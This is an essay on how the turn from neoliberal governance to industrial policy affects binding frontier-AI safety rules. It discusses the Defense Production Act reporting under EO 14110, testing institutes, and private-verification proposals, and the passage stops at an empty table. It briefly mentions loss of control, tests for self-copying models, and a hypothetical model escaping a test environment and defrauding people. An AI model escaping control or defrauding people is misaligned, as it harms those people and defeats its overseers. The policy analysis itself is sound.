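# The end of neoliberal governance and the prospects for AI safety regulation

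## What is replacing neoliberal governance, and what would count as a binding safety rule?

Neoliberal governance means governing through competitive markets, open trade and arm's-length regulators, with little state direction of investment. It took shape in the United States and Britain in the 1970s and 1980s, as governments lost faith in public ownership and price controls, and it spread to much of the world in the 1990s. Since the late 2010s, many of the same governments have gone back to subsidies, tariffs, export controls and shares in private firms. Artificial intelligence is near the centre of this shift because governments now treat chips, data centres and AI models as national assets. The shift could make it easier or harder to impose safety rules on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, depending largely on what neoliberal governance was and what counts as a rule.

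Neoliberal ideas came from economists such as Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, who held that markets gather and use scattered information better than any central planner can. In policy, these ideas became lower taxes, privatisation, deregulation and free trade. Many poorer countries had less choice about adopting these policies. Phenomenal World's *Beyond Neoliberalism?* (2025) describes how the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the capital markets pressed these countries to adopt them, while their governments often went on owning and promoting companies.

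### Freer markets, more rules

Neoliberal governments did not simply withdraw and leave companies alone, as is commonly believed. We therefore can't assume that a more active state will regulate companies more, including on AI safety.

When European governments sold their state companies, they created new regulators to oversee them. Giandomenico Majone (1994), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe*, called the result a "regulatory state", which relies on rules and specialised agencies instead of ownership and planning. Britain set up an office to regulate telecommunications in 1984, then one each for gas, water and electricity by 1990. These offices controlled prices, enforced companies' licence terms and took complaints from customers. The British competition authority also gained the power to examine the utilities, which it had lacked while the state owned them.

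Majone thought that selling state-owned companies tended to strengthen the state as a regulator. A state that owns companies pursues many goals at once, such as jobs, regional development, new technology and national security, while a regulator's only justification is to correct market failures such as monopoly or harm to outsiders. Regulators do fail, often because the industry captures them. State ownership failed too, with politicians and trade unions capturing the managers and neither parliament nor the courts in effective control.

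The political scientist Steven Vogel, in *Freer Markets, More Rules*, reached a similar view by comparing telecommunications and finance in Britain and Japan. He found that governments wrote more rules as they freed markets, each in its own national style, and that they drove the process far more than private lobbies did. In a later essay for ProMarket, Vogel added that American "deregulation" of airlines, telecommunications and finance often relied on extra regulation to make competition work. The pattern lasted, and *The independence of regulatory authorities* (2010) concluded that Majone's thesis had proved more accurate than many sceptics expected, citing the worldwide spread of independent agencies.

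Some industries also won looser regulation during this period. Vogel's essay describes "deregulatory capture", in which an industry wins over its regulators to get fewer rules. American banks lobbied successfully to end the legal separation of commercial and investment banking, and they fought the regulation of derivatives. Companies can use the same influence against health and safety rules, but there they usually face a stronger public lobby.

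Neoliberal governance left a mixed inheritance, which includes the independent agencies, published duties and courts that hear appeals that a safety rule needs. Majone (1998) contrasted the older interventionist state, which concentrated power at the centre, with the regulatory state, which delegated it to agencies and judges. If intervention is coming back, power may return to the centre too. This is only an inference from Majone's contrast, and the 2020s could turn out differently, but it is reason enough not to assume that a more interventionist state will regulate better.

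### The turn to industrial policy

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries grow, through subsidies, procurement, ownership, permits or trade rules. Its distinguishing feature, according to *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), is that the government deliberately chooses to promote one activity and, by implication, not another.

For decades American officials avoided the term "industrial policy". In April 2023 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, openly defended the practice at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) rejected several assumptions of the previous era. He argued that markets had not always put capital to productive use, since whole supply chains had moved abroad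 and the United States now made only about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors. He also argued that trade had not made China and Russia more cooperative, and that its gains had not reached many working people.

Sullivan proposed replacing those assumptions with public investment in chosen sectors. The main example was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. He paired this investment with export restrictions on a few advanced technologies, an approach he called "a small yard and high fence". He did not propose a general return to protection. The trade-weighted average American tariff was 2.4 percent in 2023, which he described in the speech as historically low. In 2025 the second Trump administration raised tariffs far above that level.

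The government also began to buy shares. In August 2025 it took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel by converting money still due under the CHIPS Act and a related programme into stock, according to Infrastructure Brief's *U.S. Equity Stakes Recast Industrial Policy Boundaries*. S&P Global's *FACTBOX* lists other holdings acquired that year, including 15 percent of the rare-earths miner MP Materials and a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries special rights over the company's decisions. By mid-2026 *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, had counted thirty such deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion in total, seventeen of them made by the Commerce Department. Later counts are higher. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, notes that no agency publishes an official list, which is presumably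 why the totals differ.

Governments have bought stakes in companies before, usually to rescue them. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, argues that Washington's new stakes are bids for control and have no exit strategy. If so, Washington has taken back some of the owner's role that Majone thought governments were better off without.

### How big is the change?

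Several teams have tried to count industrial-policy measures, and their totals seem at first hard to reconcile. Juhász and colleagues report counts from a language model trained to identify measures with an industrial-policy aim in Global Trade Alert, a public inventory of government measures that affect trade. The worldwide total rose from 34 in 2010 to 228 in 2017, then jumped to 705 in 2018, before the pandemic, and reached 1,568 in 2022. The richest fifth of countries accounted for about three quarters of the measures over the whole period. Import tariffs, the most visible symbol of the turn to industrial policy, made up less than 1.2 percent of the measures, while subsidies and export measures made up almost 90 percent.

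A second count comes from the team behind the inventory, working with the IMF. Their database goes back to 2009 (Global Trade Alert, *New Industrial Policy Observatory (NIPO)*, 2026). Martín Espejo's *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (2026) uses it to show that China, the European Union and the United States together took about 1,100 selective measures a year before 2020, about 1,800 in 2020 and 2021, and close to 1,900 a year from 2022 to 2024.

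That is a rise of about 70 percent, whereas the earlier count rose almost sevenfold between 2017 and 2022. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. The observatory includes any selective measure that affects a listed strategic product, such as semiconductors, even when the government gave no reason for it, so its starting level is far higher. Neither count accounts for the size of each measure. Juhász and colleagues point out that a subsidy to one firm and China's reorganisation of its entire shipbuilding industry can each count as one measure.

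There is little doubt that governments are making more use of industrial policy. Across 75 countries, they introduced 2.5 times as many industrial policy measures in 2025 as in an average year before the pandemic, according to Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*. Governments kept many of their emergency measures after 2020, whereas they had let such measures lapse after earlier crises.

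Governments used plenty of industrial policy during the neoliberal decades without advertising it, which weakens the case for a clean break with neoliberalism. In *The United States as an Active Industrial Policy Nation*, Ju, Li and Wei (2026) examined all 12,167 acts of Congress and 6,030 presidential orders from 1973 to 2022. On average, more than five laws and three orders a year contained new industrial policies, whichever party held power. For the years from 2008, they found roughly four times as many American policies as Global Trade Alert had recorded. Juhász and colleagues recall that Ronald Reagan protected steel and car makers and that Margaret Thatcher used financial incentives to attract Japanese car plants.

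The scale, the ownership stakes and the stated reasons do seem new. Martín Espejo found that between 2009 and 2016 governments mostly justified their measures by competitiveness. From 2020 to 2022, the United States cited national security or geopolitics for more than a third of the measures for which it stated a motive, and the share kept growing. Ju and colleagues, with their longer record, find security about as common a justification as competitiveness throughout, so even this shift may partly be one of emphasis. Martín Espejo expects security measures to last longer than others, because they rarely have an end date and other countries find them hard to challenge. AI is now among the targets, and Angeles and Sancho (2026), in *GTA Monthly Roundup*, name faster support for AI, chips and quantum technology as one of the main trends of June 2026.

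### Three versions of the new order

People who agree that governments should steer the economy have very different goals for it. Three versions of this idea have competed in the United States, with different implications for AI.

The progressive version combines public investment with stronger unions, limits on corporate power and climate goals. Phenomenal World traces President Biden's domestic programme to a 2015 report that the economist Joseph Stiglitz led for the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Progressives are comfortable with regulation, but they do not always support rules against extreme AI risks. In *Will AI upend or reinforce the neoliberal order?*, published about a year after ChatGPT's launch, the labour organiser Andrea Dehlendorf called for robust public oversight of AI. She also complained that groups with money from the technology industry were shifting Congress's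 attention from existing harms to long-term existential risks.

The nationalist version prioritises domestic manufacturing and independence from China, and favours tariffs as the means. Its supporters have conflicting aims on AI. Many distrust the big technology companies as much as the left does and would happily see the government restrain them, but they also want the United States to beat China, and those same companies are the ones competing with it.

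The third version is dealmaking between the government and chosen firms. Washington Examiner's *List* (2025) collects examples from Trump's second term, from taking ownership stakes to steering foreign governments' spending, and notes how far they depart from the free-market philosophy that leading Republicans had promoted for decades. Shortly after the 2024 election, *Will "Post-Neoliberalism" Mean Unfettered Markets or Unfettered Industrial Policy?* had predicted something close to this. It argued that the technology figures around Trump wanted public money for the things they sold, such as space travel and defence technology, even though they looked like libertarians.

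Dealmaking is the hardest of the three to reconcile with safety rules. A deal binds only the firm that signs it, outsiders may never see its terms, and the two sides can change them whenever both agree. A deal can still give a government real power over a company, so the controls that the US government placed on model releases in 2026 without a licensing law need to be discussed separately.

In practice the versions overlap. Sullivan's speech mixed progressive aims with security ones, and the Trump administration combines nationalist tariffs with deals.

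### Has neoliberalism ended at all?

Some scholars think it is too early to declare neoliberalism over. Christophers (2023), in *Calling time on the neoliberalism debate*, wrote a month after Sullivan's speech and found the excitement about it baffling. Reliance on markets was only one part of neoliberalism, alongside privatisation, deregulation, a smaller welfare state and weaker unions, and industrial policy need not reverse any of those. Christophers adds that markets were often the least developed part. In 2020, more than half of EU member states still had some state control over retail electricity prices, even though electricity is supposed to be a textbook case of neoliberal reform. In this account, who owns the assets and collects the profits matters more, and Biden's subsidies left both in private hands.

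Washington's later share purchases do affect ownership, but only slightly, since the government's stake in Intel is 9.9 percent. Christophers's point about deregulation has held up better. A government can direct investment while dismantling its regulators. According to Phenomenal World, the administration that bought into Intel also made cuts that left the Food and Drug Administration with 3,500 fewer staff.

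The economist Dani Rodrik takes the opposite view of the old order but is also unhappy with what has followed it. In his column *The post-neoliberal consensus is here* (Oman Observer, 2025), he declares neoliberalism dead and sees left and right converging on three beliefs: economic power has become too concentrated, people and regions left behind need good jobs, and government must help shape the economy. He says Trump's policies fail "miserably" by that standard. In his view, Trump uses the language of industrial policy while further concentrating wealth and power, which Rodrik calls "crony state capitalism".

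Christophers and Rodrik disagree more about what "neoliberalism" means than about the facts. For AI safety, whether neoliberalism in Christophers's broad sense survives matters less than whether its regulators and courts do. Under the narrower definition, which covers markets, trade and arm's-length regulation, much has changed since the late 2010s.

### What counts as a binding safety rule

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. The harms at issue are severe. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Its developers might also lose control of it and be unable to correct or stop what it does. Unlike misuse, loss of control can cause harm that no one intends, so a rule that only punishes bad users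 would not cover it. Laws on privacy, fraud and discrimination also apply to AI companies, but they address other problems.

Governments have many ways to influence the companies that build such models, and most of them fall short of a rule. A binding safety rule is a legal duty on frontier developers that meets four conditions:

1. **Published and general.** Anyone can read it, and it covers every developer that fits its terms.
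2. **Aimed at severe harm.** Its purpose is to prevent catastrophe, loss of control included.
3. **Enforceable.** Some public body has the legal powers, information and staff to make developers comply.
4. **Open to court review.** Judges can examine the rule and the decisions that officials take under it.

The conditions exclude a company's voluntary promise to test its models, because it cannot be enforced. They also exclude safety terms in a contract between one firm and one ministry, which may be strict but apply only to that firm, and subsidies with requirements attached, which reach only the firms that take the money.

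Enforcement is the condition that lawmakers can most easily satisfy on paper alone. Majone uses the sociologist Philip Selznick's definition of regulation as "sustained and focused control" by a public agency over an activity that society values. He concludes that passing a law is never enough, because regulation requires detailed knowledge of the activity and, sooner or later, a specialised agency to find facts, write rules and enforce them. He also considers judicial review especially important among the ways to hold such agencies to account.

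The four conditions are meant to make safety depend less on who happens to be in office. One could fairly object that they describe the regulatory state at its best, so a government that steers firms by other means will score badly on them. Informal power may well prevent some disasters, since officials who can telephone a chief executive may stop a dangerous release faster than any agency could. Court review, by contrast, lets companies delay or kill a rule. But officials can also drop an informal demand, perhaps because the firm has become too valuable to annoy, and nobody outside would know.

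Aircraft certification is an example of a rule that passes. In the United States, a manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The standards are public and apply to every manufacturer, so the rule is general even though the agency decides on one design at a time. They address catastrophe directly by requiring that a failure that would bring down the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance interprets as about one in a billion for each hour of flight. The FAA can refuse a certificate, or suspend one and ground the fleet. A company that loses its certificate can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board and then to a federal court. A licence for AI models could pass in the same way.

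Certification has also failed because of weak enforcement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that few pilots knew about repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Standards and courts were in place, but the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the agency's engineers did not fully understand what the software could do. In 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the agency's supervision of those employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems.

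## Does a more interventionist state have the powers and staff to make safety rules work?

The 737 MAX showed that a regulator needs more than legal authority to be effective. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, also depends on information about the companies it oversees, staff who can interpret that information, and a way to make companies comply. The turn to industrial policy has given Washington plenty of authority and some ways to collect information, but it has done little to build expertise, and the enforcement tools it provides are better suited to other purposes.

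### What intervention supplies

American presidents can do a great deal to companies without a new law. The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to mobilise industry, lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones, subsidise production and demand information. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties now use the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. Presidents therefore have plenty of authority, but it is tied to a purpose, so an agency that uses a production law to prevent harm has to argue that doing so helps production.

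Regulators have more trouble getting information about AI than they did about some earlier technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) contrasts AI with the internet, which began in 1969 as a Defense Department project. Federal agencies set the internet's protocols and paid for much of the research, so officials knew the technology firsthand and kept some influence over its core after private firms moved in. Private companies built the leading AI models with their own money, and nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry. Buying shares in a chipmaker does not give the government the information it lacks, because Intel's accounts do not show whether another company's model can help someone make a pathogen. Kim adds that the developers do not fully understand their models either. Even a government that knew everything they knew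 would have to run its own tests.

Kim looks to the regulation of genetically modified crops for a way forward. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety, without trying to match the biotechnology companies' research. The precedent is encouraging because it suggests that a government can set terms for a technology it does not own. But it fits best where a product causes harm after reaching the public, and a frontier model could cause harm while its developer is still using it internally.

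Governments usually pay too little to hire AI experts. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that AI companies can offer pay packages orders of magnitude above a government salary, and that American federal hiring is slow and outdated. Industrial policy brings new people into government, but negotiating a stake in a mining company takes bankers and lawyers, few of whom could judge whether an AI developer had tested its model properly.

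A government that subsidises companies and buys from them can hurt them in many ways, such as by delaying a permit or cancelling a contract. Threats like these may work fast, but they reach only companies that want something from the government, and officials can make them for any reason they like. Enforcing a rule, by contrast, means finding out who has broken it and imposing a penalty set by law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this for the export controls on AI chips. Both parties support those controls, but Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly and that its computer systems are outdated. A safety regulator would have less support in Congress, so it is unlikely to be better funded or equipped.

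### A safety rule built on a production law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), is the clearest test of whether industrial-policy powers can support a safety rule. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so the administration relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when needed to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly uses it to survey industries that matter to the armed forces.

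Biden gave the Commerce Department ninety days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models whose capabilities could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to report:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected these against sophisticated attackers;
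- who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what they had done in response.

Until the government published testing guidance, companies had to hand over any test results they had on biological weapons, hacking, influence operations and a model's ability to copy itself. Because it included self-copying, the scheme touched on loss of control as well as misuse.

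The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster at that threshold could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, so it could train a reportable model in about twelve days at full theoretical speed, or in about a month at 40 percent of it. By tracking clusters, officials could learn who was able to train such a model before anyone had trained one.

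On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was also considering legislation. Congress passed no such legislation that year.

BIS wanted regular reports rather than a one-time survey, so it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. Every quarter, companies would email the bureau about any reportable training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have thirty days to answer the bureau's questions. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

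BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and fifteen companies and to require 5,000 hours of work a year from them in total. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as one email every few months from about five companies. Their description leaves out the work of answering the questions, but even 1,000 hours a year each would be a small burden for companies of this size.

Because the DPA concerns production for defence, BIS had to present safety as a question of supply. It argued that the armed forces could not rely on models that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could manipulate, so officials needed to know how developers had tested them. It also wanted to learn "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of such models, so the same reports could have led to a safety measure or to a subsidy.

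Critics thought this stretched the law too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued in a brief that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible crises of supply and production, and that Biden lacked the authority for parts of his order. Section 705 seems worded broadly enough to allow a one-off survey of the AI industry. A permanent duty to report safety tests is harder to justify as an industry study, and a court might well have rejected it.

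The scheme ended before a court had to decide. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order and 77 other orders and memoranda (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). He also told his aides to review what agencies had done under them. The reporting rule was still a proposal, and the government eventually abandoned it. Four months before the revocation, BIS had judged that the 10^26 threshold exceeded all or virtually all models in use, so the scheme had had little practical effect.

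### How the scheme scores

On paper, the scheme did fairly well on the four conditions for a binding safety rule. The order was public and its thresholds applied to every developer, although BIS sent companies its detailed questions privately and kept the answers confidential. The reports covered catastrophic misuse and, to some extent, loss of control. Anyone who wilfully refused to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for these companies, but also up to a year in prison. The government could ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company could have contested the demand there.

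But the scheme only required developers to disclose their test results. They did not have to run any particular test, meet any standard or hold back a model that had done badly. The reports' main value was probably that they could have helped officials write a stronger rule later.

The four conditions leave out durability, which mattered most here. The scheme lasted less than fifteen months because one president created it with a signature and another could end it the same way. If BIS had finished its rule in time, Trump's officials would normally have had to propose a repeal, invite comments and give reasons that a court could examine. This would have slowed the repeal but probably not stopped it.

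The DPA was an unreliable legal basis because Congress gives it an expiry date. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived them that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, and a bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend them by five years. Section 705, by its own wording, outlives the Act by two years, but the U.S. Code also marks it as subject to the expiry clause, so a reluctant company could have disputed whether it was still in force.

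A statute written for AI would be more durable, mainly because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count) that the ones it enacts are hard to undo. A president can quickly use, drop or restore powers borrowed from existing statutes. Trump's order did not change the agencies' statutory authority, so a future president could restart the reporting as easily as Trump stopped it, provided the DPA was still in force.

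### Three testing bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The funding comparison and most of the recruitment details below come from Winter and Bullock (April 2026).

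| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | About a tenth of the British institute's | About ten times CAISI's | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Recruitment | Slow federal hiring, pay far below industry's | Official target for hiring from frontier companies | Slow hiring, pressure to balance nationalities |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement, including before release | By legal demand if necessary |
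| Power to compel | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand documents and access, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |

Britain has invested the most in expertise, but its institute cannot compel companies to cooperate. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But most frontier companies are American, and Winter and Bullock expect this to limit what European officials can find out.

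The AI Office also has many models to examine, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected it to struggle to examine every one that might pose a systemic risk. It would probably fall back on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, which creates only a legal presumption. Caputo warned that such thresholds lose their meaning if developers find other ways to improve models, such as giving a model more computing time to reason before it answers. The Commission can revise the threshold, but it needs staff who understand the models well enough to know when to do so.

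Voluntary testing works as long as companies find it useful, and many do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested a larger role for CAISI, and CAISI and its British counterpart have tested models together before release. But a company with something to hide can refuse, or give the testers too little time. Even the executive order Trump signed in June 2026 did not establish formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Winter and Bullock want Congress to write CAISI into law and fund it, because the next administration could easily neglect or close an agency without its own statute.

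### More intervention, fewer officials

The Commerce Department, which houses both BIS and CAISI, has made most of Washington's recent share deals. The government also still uses the DPA. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money going to projects with Republican support, most recently a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. BIS still surveys industry too. In November, according to Newsroom America, it and the Pentagon announced that they would ask about 500 manufacturers what was holding back industrial 3D printing. Officials can still use the tools that Biden used to collect AI safety tests, and they are using them to raise production.

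Meanwhile, the federal government lost roughly 300,000 civilian employees in 2025, about a tenth of its workforce, and regulators lost staff too. New money is also scarce. A stopgap law keeps most programmes at their fiscal 2026 funding until 11 December 2026, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

The civil service can shrink without weakening oversight of AI. Few companies build frontier models, so Ball thinks the government can keep track of them without a massive increase in state capacity. A small team with good pay and good access might be enough, and Ball notes that the British and American institutes had, by most accounts, hired able people despite the obstacles. If that is right, Washington could afford the necessary expertise many times over, since it spends far more on a single share purchase than a testing agency would cost in a year.

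### Building capacity before writing rules

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would separate the ability to regulate from the decision to do it. Their "radical optionality" means avoiding heavy rules for now while building up the government's capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They start from four assumptions:

1. AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years.
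2. Nobody knows what its capabilities, risks and benefits will be.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight eventually.
4. The capacity for that oversight takes years to build.

If all four hold, a government that waits for certainty will start too late, and one that writes detailed rules now will be guessing.

Most of their proposals concern information and people. Developers would publish some safety information and report sensitive details to a federal office, and auditors would later check these disclosures. Employees who warned the government of a serious danger would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. A reserve corps of private-sector experts could advise officials in an emergency.

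Agencies, rather than legislatures, would define which models a rule covers, because definitions in statutes go out of date. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

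The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit, since even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would repay the money many times over. This argument justifies nearly any expense, so it doesn't help governments choose between them. Staff may be a tighter limit than money, because only a limited number of people can evaluate a frontier model and the companies want to hire them too.

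The main objection is that nothing in the plan obliges a government to act when action is needed. Officials would know more and have more staff, but they would face richer companies and a technology that more people depended on. The danger might also stay ambiguous until it was too late. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which lawmakers would pass in advance and which would take effect only if a specified condition were met. These would help, but they are themselves binding rules, so their supporters would have to win the political fight now rather than later. Winter and Bullock reply to advocates of stricter regulation that capacity-building has a realistic chance in the near future, while proposals such as a treaty banning frontier development do not. That is a good reason to build capacity, but it does not make binding rules any easier to pass later.

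They take the opposite danger, that governments will abuse their powers, just as seriously, so their plan leaves out any large expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company over contract terms. A team that is good at testing models is much harder to misuse than powers like these.

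### Private verifiers under public supervision

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would rely less on government staff. A legislature would create a commission to license private verification bodies. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, and developers could choose one and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable for its own use of its models, for instance if one escaped from a test environment and defrauded people. Several state bills would set up broadly similar "independent verification organisations".

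Ball expects private bodies to adopt new technology, including the AI tools they would need for the job, faster than government agencies. Philanthropists might fund these bodies where Congress would not, and companies might trust them with secrets they would keep from a regulator. Ball also worries that lawyers, doctors, teachers and many others whose work AI threatens could press a single government regulator to slow the technology down or make it less useful.

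The most serious problem with the idea is that developers who can choose their own verifier may choose a lenient one. The FAA's experience with Boeing is a warning about checkers who depend on the company they check. Ball's safeguard is a collective penalty: if a verifier ignores violations, the commission can cancel its licence, and every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax verifier.

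Cancelling a verifier's licence is a blunt penalty, as Ball admits, and it becomes harsher the more companies use that verifier. If most of the industry used the same one, cancelling its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. A government counting on those companies for growth and defence would be slow to do that.

The scheme would also be voluntary, so a developer that did not fear lawsuits could stay out. Those that joined would want protection from claims over misuse, which would give them less reason to let a verifier look closely at the risk of losing control of their AI systems.

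Private verification still requires public expertise. Winter and Bullock, who like the basic idea, note that the best-known proposals for it all depend on a highly competent government office to license and supervise the verifiers. Someone there must be able to tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one, which takes much the same skill as testing the model.

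## Does a state that funds AI firms regulate them harder or more gently?

A government that has subsidised a company, bought its shares or come to rely on its growth loses something whenever a regulator slows that company down, so its officials may prefer a lenient audit even when they can tell it from a rigorous one. But the government can also use its support as leverage by attaching safety duties to the money. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on how badly the company needs the help.

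### Support with strings attached

Conditionality means tying public support for a firm to duties the firm must meet. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) uses a narrower definition, in which a condition must require more than the result the subsidy already pays for. If a government subsidises exports, for example, a rise in exports does not count. The extra requirement is something the firm would normally regard as a cost, such as training its workers or cutting its emissions. A duty to let outsiders test an AI model before release would fit this definition.

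Mazzucato and Rodrik sort conditions along four dimensions:

- the behaviour they target, which may be access to the product at a fair price, the direction of the firm's work, profit-sharing with the state, or reinvestment of profits;
- whether the terms are fixed for everyone or open to negotiation;
- how the state and the firm share the losses if a project fails and the gains if it succeeds;
- whether anyone measures compliance, and against what criteria.

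A safety duty would count as a condition on the direction of a firm's work. Fixed terms would suit it better than negotiated ones, because the duty should apply to all firms alike and negotiated terms differ from firm to firm. Compliance would also be unusually hard to measure, because few officials can judge a laboratory's tests.

Economists tend to worry that close dealings with companies lead to capture. Mazzucato and Rodrik answer that a government without aims of its own is easier to capture, and that attaching conditions to public money makes firms give something in return. They argue that officials need what the sociologist Peter Evans called "embedded autonomy", meaning enough contact with firms to know what to ask for and enough independence to insist on it, because contact without independence leaves the state serving the firms.

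The CHIPS Act attached conditions to its $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies. Recipients could not significantly expand chip production in China for ten years or do certain joint research with Chinese state-linked entities. They also could not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and large projects that earned far more than forecast had to pay some of the excess to the government. The restrictions involving China, which served national security, had the firmest enforcement. According to Mazzucato and Rodrik, the Act was otherwise unclear about what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

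Vishnu Venugopalan, reviewing the paper's 2026 journal version, concludes that conditions work when they are clear, monitored and enforced. Some cases went badly. Political favouritism, and in places organised crime, undermined Italy's regional subsidies. South Korea set demanding targets for its conglomerates and got extraordinary growth, but the state came to depend on these companies and had to keep bailing them out.

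Biology offers a precedent for using funding to prevent a disaster, which was not the main aim in any of these cases. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, published safety rules for experiments that combine genes from different organisms. Any institution that took NIH money for such work had to follow them. Private companies did not have to, although many chose to. NIH could demand a lot of university scientists because they had few other sources of funding.

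### Data centres on federal land

The Biden administration tried to use land in a similar way. Biden issued Executive Order 14141, published as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* in the Federal Register (2025), six days before he left office. The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to find sites they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centres. The companies would pay for construction and bring enough new clean power to run the sites. They would also have to meet security requirements for their buildings and staff, and help the government assess how the models they developed there could affect national security.

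These terms would have applied only to companies that signed a lease, and they dealt more with theft and foreign enemies than with losing control of a model. But they tied a valuable public resource to an examination of the models themselves, which the CHIPS Act never did.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, apparently before anyone had signed a lease, through a new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revocation also removed the security and testing terms. Under the new order, the Commerce Department was to offer loans, grants and tax incentives for large data centres, but the order did not require safety tests in return.

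### How often industrial policy mentions safety

These two orders may be unrepresentative. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They scored 91 laws, orders and other policy texts on five subjects: industrial policy, national security, safety, civil rights and antitrust. They defined the main parts of each subject, which for safety include testing requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They then split each text into overlapping 200-word passages and used an AI model to convert the passages and definitions into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings.

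A text's score on one part of a subject, such as testing requirements, is the similarity between the definition of that part and the closest passage in the text. The subject's score is a weighted average of its parts' scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, though most similarity scores fall between 40 and 65. The scores measure how closely the language matches a subject, not its legal effect, so a clause that exempts companies from testing could score as high as one that requires it.

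The table gives averages calculated from the individual scores that Carvão and colleagues list.

| Group of texts | Industrial policy | National security | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
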